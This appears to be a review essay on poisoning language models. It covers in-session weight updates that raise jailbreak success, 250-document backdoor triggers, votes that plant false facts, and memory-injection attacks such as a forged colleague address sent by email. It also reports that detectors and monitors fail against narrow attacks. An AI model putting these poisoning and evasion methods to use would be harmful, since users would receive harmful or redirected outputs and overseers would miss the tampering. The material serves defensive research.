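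Surprise can work well as a filter when all the input is worth learning. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, tested an image classifier that learned 1,000 classes in sequence and replayed stored examples to avoid forgetting. Storing only the surprising examples halved the store, and the classifier still recognised 84.2 per cent of images from the oldest classes, against 83.7 per cent when it stored everything. Every image showed something the classifier was supposed to learn, so the new images were also useful ones. If the input had included junk, the same filter would have favoured the junk.

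The same study suggests what might happen if a flood crowded old examples out of the store. When the classifier replayed examples from only its five most recent tasks, its accuracy on the oldest classes fell to 41.2 per cent, worse than with no replay. Mouchon argues that a memory held in continually changing weights, as in Titans, loses whatever it stops rewriting, because each new item degrades the old ones. He did not test this on Titans. He proposes storing examples as separate records that later input never alters. That would prevent overwriting, but if the store has limited room, a flood could still push out old records, as it can in a text store.

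## Poisoning weights that update during a conversation

An operator could make an ordinary chat model learn during use, without a new design like Titans, by attaching an adapter and training it a little on every message so that the model adjusts to the user's subject and vocabulary. The user's messages would then be training data as well as questions. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, simulated such a service to test whether an attacker could use it to get harmful requests answered.

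Each session starts with an adapter that has no effect. After the model answers each message, the service takes one small training step that makes the message's text easier for the model to predict. It does not train on the model's replies. The service keeps the adapter between messages and discards it when the session ends. The attacker, like any other user, can only send messages and read replies. He sends twelve messages per session. The service trains on the first eleven, and the twelfth is the harmful request.

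### The same messages with updates on and off

A long conversation can make a model less likely to refuse even if its weights never change, because the earlier turns stay in the context. Feng and colleagues therefore ran every session twice with the same twelve messages, once with weight updates and once without. They used 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and four open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Another model scored the last reply from 1 to 10 for harmful compliance, and a score of 7 or more counted as a successful attack. In the table, "single answer" means the model's most likely reply, and "best of ten" means that at least one of ten sampled replies succeeded.

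| Model | Single answer, updates off | Single answer, updates on | Best of ten, updates off | Best of ten, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, updates added 13.00 percentage points for single answers and 22.25 points for best of ten. With 100 behaviours per model, a gap of 10 points could be partly chance, but updates raised the rate in all eight comparisons. The scoring model's labels matched human labels on 192 of 200 replies, and all eight errors overstated the harm. Such errors would inflate the rates both with and without updates, so they probably affect the difference less.

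Updates helped the attacker mainly by making the attack work on more behaviours. Without them, the attack worked on Llama for 20 behaviours, succeeding in about seven of ten tries on those. With updates, it worked for 51, succeeding in between five and six of ten tries. Single-answer figures therefore understate how much updates help an attacker who can ask for another reply.

The updates also changed the model's earlier replies, which stayed in the conversation. To separate the two effects, the researchers combined the transcript from one run with the adapter from the other, using Qwen3-8B. Best-of-ten success was 67 per cent with neither change, 71 per cent with only the trained adapter, 80 per cent with only the altered transcript and 85 per cent with both. Most of the increase therefore came through the earlier replies, and resetting the adapter just before the last message would not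 have removed it. For single answers the adapter mattered more. It alone raised success from 59 to 66 per cent, while the altered transcript alone raised it to 60.

### How much gibberish would count

The service does not train equally on every message. It uses a rule from TLM, a method that Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, designed to adapt a model to a new field using nothing but the questions it receives. Let s be the log-perplexity of a message, which is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The message then gets the weight

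w = λ · exp(s − τ) if s > τ, and 0 otherwise.

This is also surprise-based storage, but it uses the surprise of the whole model instead of that of a small memory. TLM sets λ to 0.1 and τ to 3, so a message at s = 4 gets a weight of 0.27 and one at s = 8 gets 14.8, about 55 times as much, because e⁴ ≈ 55. Gibberish could get an even larger weight. If a model assigned equal probability to each of 128,000 tokens, a string of random tokens would have a log-perplexity of about 11.8 and more than 2,000 times the weight of the message at s = 4.

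Hu and colleagues adopted the rule because, in their tests, training on inputs that the model predicted badly helped more than training on inputs it predicted well, and very predictable ones could even do harm. But the benchmarks in the main experiments consisted of genuine questions and instructions, so, as in Mouchon's test with images, the input contained no junk. The rule also contributed little to TLM's success. On four sets of domain questions, it improved the scores by 0.6 to 5.1 per cent compared with training on everything. An operator worried about junk could probably do without the rule.

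The optimiser, which turns these weighted errors into changes to the adapter, undoes much of the weighting. *Adam* (2014) describes an optimiser that divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Multiplying every gradient by the same number therefore leaves the step unchanged, and the learning rate roughly limits how far any one parameter can move in a step. Feng and colleagues used AdamW, a variant that treats gradients the same way. Raising τ from 0, the value in their main tests, to 3 made the weight on each error about 20 times smaller, but attack success changed by at most 4 percentage points.

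But this cancellation is complete only if every message's gradient is scaled by the same factor. In an invented example using Adam's usual settings, a single adapter weight receives a gradient of 1 from each of ten ordinary messages, then a gradient of 55 from gibberish. The gibberish moves the weight by only about half the learning rate, less than an ordinary message did. However, its gradient stays in Adam's running averages, where it accounts for 89 per cent of the next step and 69 per cent of the step ten messages after the gibberish. By then, the steps have also shrunk to a quarter of their normal size. One burst of gibberish would therefore not move the adapter far, but it could keep the adapter from learning much else for the rest of a session.

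### Training on harmless text instead

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* comes closest to testing junk input with a control that changes only the training text. The model still received and answered the attacker's messages, but the service trained it on different text. The table gives best-of-ten success.

| Text used for training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
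| None (updates off) | 67% | 69% | 20% | 19% | 43.8% |
| The attacker's messages | 85% | 85% | 51% | 43% | 66.0% |
| Harmless questions on the same topic | 64% | 66% | 30% | 14% | 43.5% |
| Harmful messages on another topic | 72% | 74% | 26% | 21% | 48.3% |
| Harmless instructions on other topics | 67% | 58% | 21% | 28% | 43.5% |

Harmless text made no difference on average, although results for individual models shifted by up to 11 points in either direction. Harmful messages on an unrelated topic added less than 5 points. Weight changes alone therefore do not explain the attack, which needs training text that is both harmful and on the subject of the final request.

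The unrelated instructions came from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary, well-formed requests, so the researchers did not test random text or gibberish. The control is good evidence that irrelevant text doesn't lead to harmful answers through this kind of update. But the researchers scored only harmful compliance, so they did not test whether an adapter trained on junk answers honest questions less well.

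When the attacker sent the final request at every turn, updates still made little difference on three models, changing best-of-ten success by no more than 2 points, but on Llama they raised it from 4 to 26 per cent. Updates did not consistently help two other published multi-turn attacks, which avoid openly harmful messages until the end.

The effect was also narrow. Without any conversation history, Qwen3-8B complied with 1 per cent of the final requests in single answers. With an adapter from an attack session, it complied with 8 per cent of the requests the session had targeted, but only 2.1 per cent of requests from the other 99 behaviours.

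### Screening the messages or watching the weights

Feng and colleagues tried two safeguards, and the one that worked screens the text. Qwen3Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, examined each of the first eleven messages separately and flagged at least one message in each of the 100 attack sequences. On average, the first flag came at message 6.56, when the service would already have trained on five or six messages. The attacker didn't try to evade the filter, and the researchers don't report how often it would interrupt harmless conversations. Because the filter targets unsafe content, it isn't designed to stop gibberish or a false statement about a harmless subject.

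The other safeguard, a perplexity-based detector, checks only the weights. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) proposed it in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* because a model trained towards complying with harmful requests should get better at predicting harmful answers. The provider keeps a private set of 100 such answers and measures how much each one's perplexity falls after the update. The score is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. In the paper's own tests, the detector caught every attack and raised false alarms on at most 2 per cent of harmless training requests.

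On Qwen3-8B, the detector flagged none of Feng and colleagues' 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. Recalibrating the threshold did not help. Scoring each update separately at the original threshold flagged 80 per cent of the attacks but also 81 per cent of 400 sessions built from ordinary users' messages.

The detector probably failed because the two attacks change the model differently. In Antonelli and colleagues' detector tests, the attacker supplied examples of harmful requests together with the opening of a compliant answer. These taught the model to comply in general, and examples from one category of harm usually made it comply in the others too. Feng and colleagues' service trained on messages alone, and this training mostly affected one request. The provider's 100 harmful answers became easier to predict on average, but the change was small compared with how much it varied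 between answers, so the score stayed below the threshold. A provider that tests its detector only on broad attacks could easily miss narrow ones.

### Updates that last for one answer

Antonelli and colleagues studied systems that train briefly before each answer and then restore the original weights. These systems have no memory in the usual sense, but they show how little training it can take to weaken a refusal. The researchers tested seven open models on 50 harmful requests and sampled ten replies to each.

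When the system trained an adapter only on the plain request, with no attacker adding anything, average best-of-ten compliance rose from 4 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure overstates the typical effect, because the researchers used the number of training steps that gave the worst result for each model. With the same number of steps for every model, the averages lie between about 6 and 13 per cent. Compliance barely changed in the two largest models, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters.

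When the model trained on a few harmful examples, the average reached 95 per cent, again at the number of training steps that gave the highest figure. Placing the same examples in the context without training gave about 11 per cent, so the high average came from the change to the weights. Tests through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, gave similar results and reached 100 per cent on a model with 120 billion parameters.

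Heavy training on one prompt can also make a model repeat itself or produce nonsense. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 such replies, and a standard AI judge classified all of them as harmful. The researchers therefore added a check that discards meaningless replies. Without this check, researchers can mistake a broken model for a compliant one.

### Learning from a majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. The system samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the model for agreeing with it. This can go wrong without an attacker. As *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, if a wrong answer wins the vote, the system rewards it and gives the right answer nothing, so the wrong answer wins by a larger margin next time. False majorities are more common on harder questions.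 Bad records in agents' logs also produce more bad records, but here the errors end up in the weights.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, mixed harmful prompts into competition maths problems and let five small models learn from the mixture through test-time reinforcement learning. They conclude that the method amplifies whatever the model already tends to do, so a model that mostly refuses will refuse more and one that mostly complies will comply more.

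Their results support the first half of the claim better than the second. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt set, harmful compliance fell in 13, stayed the same in one and rose in one, from 82 to 94 per cent. In one case it fell to zero even though the model had initially complied with 74 per cent of the prompts. Khattar and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the system's voting on the last token of each answer. Refusals tend to end alike, while harmful answers end in many different ways, so refusals can win the vote even when they are in the minority.

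Adding 50 ordinary, harmless instructions to the maths problems had the opposite effect, raising harmful compliance in all five models by 2 to 16 percentage points. In Feng and colleagues' control, training on ordinary instructions had made no difference on average. The results may differ because test-time reinforcement learning rewards the model for the answers it gives to instructions, which may strengthen its general willingness to comply, whereas TLM only makes the wording of the instruction more predictable.

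The models also lost accuracy in mathematics. Each learned from the same maths problems with and without the added prompts. Training with the prompts took extra steps to make up for the larger set. The table shows accuracy for three of the five models.

| Model | Before learning | Maths only | Harmful prompts added | Harmless prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% | 33.7% |
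| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% | 9.5% |

Qwen kept most of what it had learned, while Llama-3.2-3B ended up worse than when it started. Across all five models, harmful prompts lowered scores by 1.5 to 14.0 percentage points compared with learning from maths alone. The small differences mean little because the set had only about 83 problems. In the training logs, some models began using the same stock phrases for many problems, and one often wrote that a problem was a classic and the answer was 0.

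An attacker can do more damage with prompts that combine a harmful request with a maths problem, so that the reward for solving the problem also strengthens compliance with the request. These prompts raised Llama-3-8B's compliance from about 1 per cent to 45 per cent and reduced its maths accuracy to 3.3 per cent. With another set of prompts, the same model's compliance rose for the first 100 steps and then returned to its starting level. In the case shown, a filter that rewarded only numerical answers stopped the plain harmful prompts, but the combined ones passed because they also produced a number.

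### One session or every user

In Feng and colleagues' service, an attacker poisons only his own session. He may obtain a harmful answer, but nobody else's model changes, and the adapter disappears when he leaves. Other users would be at risk from text they paste in themselves. If a user copied a stranger's email into a message, the service would train on the email too, and the resulting changes to the adapter would last for the rest of the session. Feng and colleagues did not test this case.

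A service that trained one adapter on everybody's messages would be far more exposed. Khattar and colleagues' experiments are closer to that situation, because the added prompts and the maths problems changed the same weights. Anyone relying on the model for maths would have received worse answers because of somebody else's prompts. TLM's test on a stream of incoming questions is also closer to shared learning, though it involved no attacker.

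Perplexity weighting would make sharing riskier. Suppose a service combined 100 messages into each update, 99 of them at s = 4 and one at s = 8. The single message would have about 36 per cent of the total weight, or about 96 per cent if it were at s = 11.8. The optimiser cannot correct this, because it receives only the combined gradient. Capping the weight of any one message would be a simple remedy.

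It is unknown how far a planted effect would spread through a shared adapter. The narrow result on Qwen3-8B suggests that one attacker's eleven messages would have little effect on the model's answers to other users on other subjects. But a shared adapter would keep accumulating updates, and restoring an earlier copy would undo honest updates as well as planted ones, as with a saved recurrent state.

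*LOCAL* (2026) describes a research prototype that trains adapters on the user's device while the model keeps answering. Poison in such an adapter could not reach other users, but it could outlast a session if the device kept the adapter.

None of these studies names a commercial chat service that trains on messages as they arrive, either for one session or for all users. Antonelli and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no dedicated service for test-time training was available, so they used Tinker, where customers train their own adapters. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each interaction. This claim is general and not based on a survey of providers, but it fits the periodic retraining that companies such as OpenAI describe.

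## Retraining on junk and on user feedback

When a company retrains its model, the new training data may include recent web pages, users' conversations and their votes on answers. The retrained model reaches every user, unlike an update within one session.

Users corrupted a chatbot as early as March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, an experimental bot on Twitter. Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft soon took it offline. In a statement quoted by Ingram (2016), Microsoft called Tay a machine learning project and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". But The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reports that Tay would also repeat any message sent with the words "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Neither account establishes whether users' messages changed the model's weights, were added to a store of replies or were only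 repeated, so Tay is weak evidence about retraining.

### Training on low-quality posts

Tay's users meant to do harm. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether low-quality text can damage a model even when nobody intends it to. They took four finished chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on Twitter posts. They then briefly trained each model on example requests and answers, a step called instruction tuning, so that it would work as an assistant again.

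They defined junk in two ways. The first used length and engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while control posts had over 100 tokens and no engagement. The second used content. GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into high quality and junk, such as conspiracy theories and clickbait, and agreed with human judges 76 per cent of the time. Each set had about 1.22 million tokens, and each model trained on its set three times.

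The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with different shares of junk in its training data. The reasoning score is accuracy on school science questions that the model had to work through step by step. The long-context score measures how well the model found and combined information in texts of about 4,000 tokens.

| Share of junk | Reasoning, junk by engagement | Long context, junk by engagement | Reasoning, junk by content | Long context, junk by content |
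|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| Original model | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |

The reasoning test had 1,172 questions, so differences of 2 or 3 points could be chance, but a drop of 15 points is not. When junk made up 20 per cent of the training data, it did no clear harm under either definition. Larger shares did more damage when junk was defined by engagement, but when it was defined by content, even 80 per cent made almost no difference, and only pure junk lowered the scores much. The two engagement sets also differed more sharply from each other by design, because the researchers compared short, popular posts with long, ignored ones and left out everything in between. Length alone does not explain the result, since selecting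 posts only by popularity lowered reasoning scores by 16.6 points.

The effect of a given share of junk varied with the model and the learning rate. Llama was the most sensitive of the four models. Qwen3 4B, trained on engagement junk, scored only 3.9 points lower than its control on reasoning and 0.8 lower on long context. At a tenth of the usual learning rate, pure junk lowered Llama's long-context score by 4.3 points instead of 18.7. At ten times the usual rate, Llama scored only 40.3 even when trained on the control posts.

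Part of the damage to reasoning may be a change of style, as short posts may have taught the junk-trained Llama to answer briefly. In one analysis, 75 per cent of its wrong answers contained no reasoning. Junk lowered the model's accuracy by 14.9 points when it had to reason step by step, and by 4.6 points when it did not.

### How much clean training repaired

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model they had trained on pure engagement junk. Increasing the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples helped more than further training on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. In the best repaired models, the gap to the original narrowed from 22.9 points to 9 on long context, but only from 20.0 to 17.3 on reasoning.

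They conclude that the model has deeply internalised the damage, but the experiment doesn't show that the damage is permanent. Control posts alone had lowered reasoning by 5.1 points, so junk does not account for the whole gap. The repair material was also poorly suited to teaching a model to reason at length, since by the paper's token counts the instruction examples averaged under 120 tokens each, question and answer together. Whether more clean text or longer examples would close the gap is untested. An operator who had kept the original weights could restore them.

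### Small shares of junk in the original training

The mixtures leave open how quickly the harm fades below 20 per cent. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, examined this in models trained from scratch. They compared models trained on clean text with matched models for which they had corrupted a share ε of the training tokens, without aiming at any particular behaviour. The measured harm approximately followed

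Δ ≈ C · ε^a,

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Cutting the share from 10 to 1 per cent would reduce the harm a hundredfold if a were 2, tenfold if it were 1, and only about threefold if it were 0.5.

The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length, so a share of corrupted text that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. A simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. Training on clean text ends near a minimum of the error, where the slope is zero. A small share ε of corrupted text shifts the weights in proportion to ε, and the error rises with the square of that shift. Halder and colleagues attribute the gap between theory and measurement to rare examples that carry a lot of information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out some of the poison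 but also loses some of that information. They prove this for a simple regression model and offer it only as a hypothesis for language models.

### What 250 documents can plant

A designed payload can work at a far smaller share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities planted a backdoor meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The planted documents contained random tokens, but they were not junk input, because the researchers designed them to produce this effect.

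The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250 documents, the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

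Souly and colleagues also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples it had seen. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

The figure of 250 may not apply to other behaviours or to finished commercial models. A model can easily learn to produce gibberish after a rare phrase, but teaching an agent to take a harmful action in certain situations may require many more examples. The largest model was also small by current standards, and the main tests ended before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. That training could remove the backdoor. When the researchers trained the German-switching model to answer German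 questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. But they chose that training to counter the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't do that.

### Why share matters for junk and count for a trigger

The formula that Halder and colleagues use for training on a mixture suggests an explanation. The model minimises

L = (1 − ε) · L_clean + ε · L_poison,

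where L_clean and L_poison are its average errors on the two kinds of text. If clean and poisoned text call for different predictions in the same context, the model has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on the share ε. But if a trigger never appears in clean text, L_clean doesn't depend on what the model writes after it. The best model then produces gibberish there however small ε is, provided it has seen enough examples to learn the connection. This is a simplification, because the same weights handle both kinds of text, but it fits the results.

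If all of Xing and colleagues' mixtures were the same size, their 20 per cent of junk came to about 240,000 tokens. That junk did no clear harm, while 420,000 tokens planted a backdoor in the largest model, even though their share of the training text was more than 100,000 times smaller. The comparison is rough because one group retrained finished models and the other trained new ones. Neither study of junk fully separates the effect of junk's share from that of its amount, since more junk always meant less clean text. A better test would keep the amount of junk fixed and add clean text.

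A false belief about a well-known subject should behave more like junk than like a trigger, because clean text covers the same subject. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison made up 0.001 to 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. At a given share, the bias was roughly the same across model sizes, especially at the higher shares, even though the largest model was trained on about 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest. If only the number of planted tokens mattered, the bias should have grown with model size. Instruction tuning weakened the bias, leaving about 40 per cent in the smallest model and under 15 per cent in one with 709 million parameters.

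### Getting planted text past the filters

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so they assumed a write rate of 1. Graf and colleagues estimated the rate for comments posted on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. Software that extracts the text kept 71.9 per cent of simulated planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for language and quality. The overall rate is

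0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 comments into the training data, or about 6,300 if he tried only pages with comment sections. But these comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the effect of 250 documents. The estimate also doesn't account for moderators deleting comments, and it uses the filters of an openly documented training set, while commercial developers may filter more strictly.

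Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. Rewriting would therefore probably stop the payload that Souly and colleagues tested, but a plausible lie is more likely to get through.

### Votes that teach a false fact

User votes can also corrupt a model if its developer trains on them, because an approving vote makes the model more likely to give similar answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user can plant false knowledge through votes without writing any of the answers. Their attacker uses prompts that make the model about equally likely to state a truth or a falsehood, and approves the falsehood when it appears. The even chance matters because a vote teaches the model little if it would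 have given that answer anyway.

The main tests used Zephyr-7B, an open model, and 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the attacker. One planted claim described an invented animal as real. In two-option questions, the model chose this claim 5 per cent of the time before training and 65 per cent after the stronger version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 per cent. With only 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time.

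The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 malicious examples out of 5,000, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. With 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16 per cent of the time. Being limited to votes seriously weakened the attack, since the model repeated the false answers in 93 per cent of open answers when the researchers wrote them into the training data themselves.

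Insecure code was the exception, with the model leaving out a security check in 60 per cent of open programming answers after 200 malicious examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model between behaviours it already knows is easier than teaching it a new fact. The training method also matters. The results so far come from KTO, which learns from individual votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the paper reports 11 per cent for questions with two options and 5 per cent for open answers. Even the 11 per cent is far below the 65 per cent reported with KTO, although the paper calls the effects comparable.

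Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of malicious votes, not their share. But the ordinary votes in their experiment came from a general collection of requests, so few of them probably concerned the planted claims. MINJA had a similar advantage when the log held no correct records about the victim. In a real service, other users might ask the same question and reject the false answer, and their votes would train the model against it. This would matter less for a subject that nobody else asks about. The researchers also couldn't test the safeguards of commercial services, which may discard repetitive votes from one account before training.

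A provider would have trouble noticing such an attack from ordinary test scores. Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60 per cent after the votes about the invented animal. The model that Souly and colleagues taught to switch languages scored within about one percentage point of the clean version on standard benchmarks. Large amounts of junk are easier to catch before release because they lower the scores that developers already check.

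## Defences and how well they have held up

A developer can test a retrained model before releasing it, but a text store keeps changing while people use it, so its defences have to work on each incoming document, each new record and each retrieval. An attacker can study a defence and reword the text to get past it, but few published tests include such an attacker.

### Warnings in the prompt

Pulipaka and colleagues ran the most informative test, trying four ways of telling an assistant not to save memories from documents. The first is a short warning in the system prompt to treat outside content as untrusted. The second is a longer warning produced by an automated search, in which a language model rewrites the current warning using cases where that warning failed or blocked a legitimate request. The third, marking, encloses the document in labels identifying it as untrusted and adds a reminder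 after it. The fourth combines marking with the short warning.

The researchers tested each defence against their original attack and an adapted one. To adapt the attack, they repeated their search for attack wordings with access to the defended prompt. The table gives write rates for behaviour goals when the assistant writes its own memory, with the original attack first and the adapted one second. Without a defence, the original attack's rates ranged from 64.2 per cent on Claude to 99.8 per cent on GPT-5.5.

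| Model | Short warning | Optimised warning | Marking | Marking and short warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 / 93.2% | 0 / 2.6% | 69.6 / 84.0% | 16.0 / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 / 90.4% | 1.2 / 15.2% | 4.6 / 4.8% | 1.8 / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 / 6.6% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6 / 98.8% | 6.2 / 64.6% | 4.8 / 3.2% | 3.4 / 3.0% |
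| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4 / 96.6% | 0.4 / 25.2% | 78.8 / 67.4% | 68.2 / 56.4% |

(The paper's text gives DeepSeek's 25.2 per cent as 21.8. The table here follows the paper's own table.)

The same short warning stopped every attack on Gemini and almost none on the GPT models. The optimised warning was the best defence against the original attack, but on Kimi the adapted attack raised the write rate from 6.2 to 64.6 per cent. Marking worked well on Kimi and GPT-5.5 and poorly on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Choosing the best defence for each model could have kept the write rate at or below 3.4 per cent under either attack on every model except DeepSeek. Nobody tested the optimised warning together with marking, which might have covered the weaknesses of both.

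Marking may be less robust than it looks here. The paper's counts include only three attacks, one of them the older fake user review, so all four defences seem to have been tested against a single adapted attack. An attacker who tailored the text to one model and one defence might do better.

The optimised warning seems to fit the original attack too closely. At the end of the search, it gave the right result in all 24 validation cases. On 100 new cases with the adapted attack, Kimi K2.5 still wrote to memory 38 per cent of the time, even though the search had used that model. The warning describes the usual form of the original attack at some length, which may have led the model to look for that form.

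To check whether the two warnings harm normal use, the researchers gave each model 70 direct requests to remember something under each warning. The models saved something in 839 of 840 cases, and the saved note matched the request in 95 per cent. The optimised warning allows a save only when the user's typed message explicitly asks for one, so it would switch off the automatic memory that saves details the user mentions in passing. The test could not detect this, the main drawback, because it contained only explicit requests. The optimised warning also tells the model not to mention the hidden instruction, so a user would never learn that a file was hostile.

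### Scanning the document first

A separate model can read a document before the assistant does and cut out any hidden instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues tested five open models as scanners on documents that each contained one of 20 fixed attack texts. The best, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9 per cent of these documents and no clean ones. It also located the start and end of the attack text in 96 to 99 per cent of cases, by a fairly loose standard. The two smallest models flagged 68 to 88 per cent of the documents containing attacks.

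These are the best detection figures in the study, but the scanner faced an easier test than the assistants did. The 20 texts were ready-made templates, and none came from the search that had produced the successful attack. No attacker tried to write text that the scanner would miss. Nor did any attacker try to evade the filter that Feng and colleagues used on messages that update a model's weights.

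The researchers also tried to detect the attack from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces as the model reads and that the model uses to compute its output. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on these numbers to separate poisoned documents from clean ones. With 125 documents and their poisoned versions as training data, the best probes for six open models reached an AUROC of about 0.95 to 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on one model was useless on another until the researchers rotated one model's activations to match the other's, which raised its AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85.

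The clean documents had nothing inserted in them, so a probe might be reacting to any request that doesn't belong in the document. If so, it would also flag a harmless note such as "please reply by Friday". Adding harmless requests to the clean set would settle this. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe, which for commercial assistants means the company that runs them.

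A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many attacks, because most documents are clean and a threshold low enough to catch most attacks may raise too many false alarms. *MEMSAD* (2026) proposes a detector that reaches an AUROC of 0.914 against MINJA but catches only 40 per cent of that attack's records at the chosen threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that one document in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. In 10,000 documents it would catch nine or ten attacks and raise about 500 false alarms, so about 98 per cent of its alarms would be false and staff would soon stop reading them.

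### Rules for what may enter memory

Scanners look for hidden instructions, but a false statement in a polite email contains none. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) built such an attack, GhostWriter, and a defence, AM-Sentry. The attacker sends the user an email or calendar invitation, which the user's agent processes automatically. One message claims that a colleague has a new email address. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the email goes to the attacker.

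One study tested 16 poisoning scenarios on five memory systems, including A-MEM, Letta and Mem0, running each system with four small or older models. Every agent started with memories of a simulated working week. The agents stored the poison in about 98 per cent of cases, and about 60 per cent of the attacks later changed their behaviour. ExpeL, which keeps records of past tasks and treats them as examples, was the least affected. PromptArmor, the filter that did best in MPBench, caught 85 per cent of the messages worded as orders but only 6 per cent of those worded as facts or polite requests.

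AM-Sentry judges each candidate memory before the system stores it. It has three levels. At the first, a language model decides only whether the memory will be useful, which stopped few attacks on three of the four models. At the second, the model gives four scores between 0 and 1: u for usefulness, r for reliability, o for how well it can identify the source, and t for the type of content. Plain code then computes

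U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o),

and admits the memory if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

Because of the type score, the formula protects against instructions from strangers but hardly at all against false information from them. An instruction has t = 1 and an untrusted email has o = 0.2, so V is 0.8 and the system rejects the memory. Contact information has t = 0.1, so a colleague's new address in the same email gets a V of only 0.08. If the model rates the address as essential (u = 1) and completely unreliable (r = 0), U is still 0.6 and the system stores it. A plain fact has t = 0, so V is zero whoever sent it. This may help explain why the second level still admitted at least 70 per cent of the attacks on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

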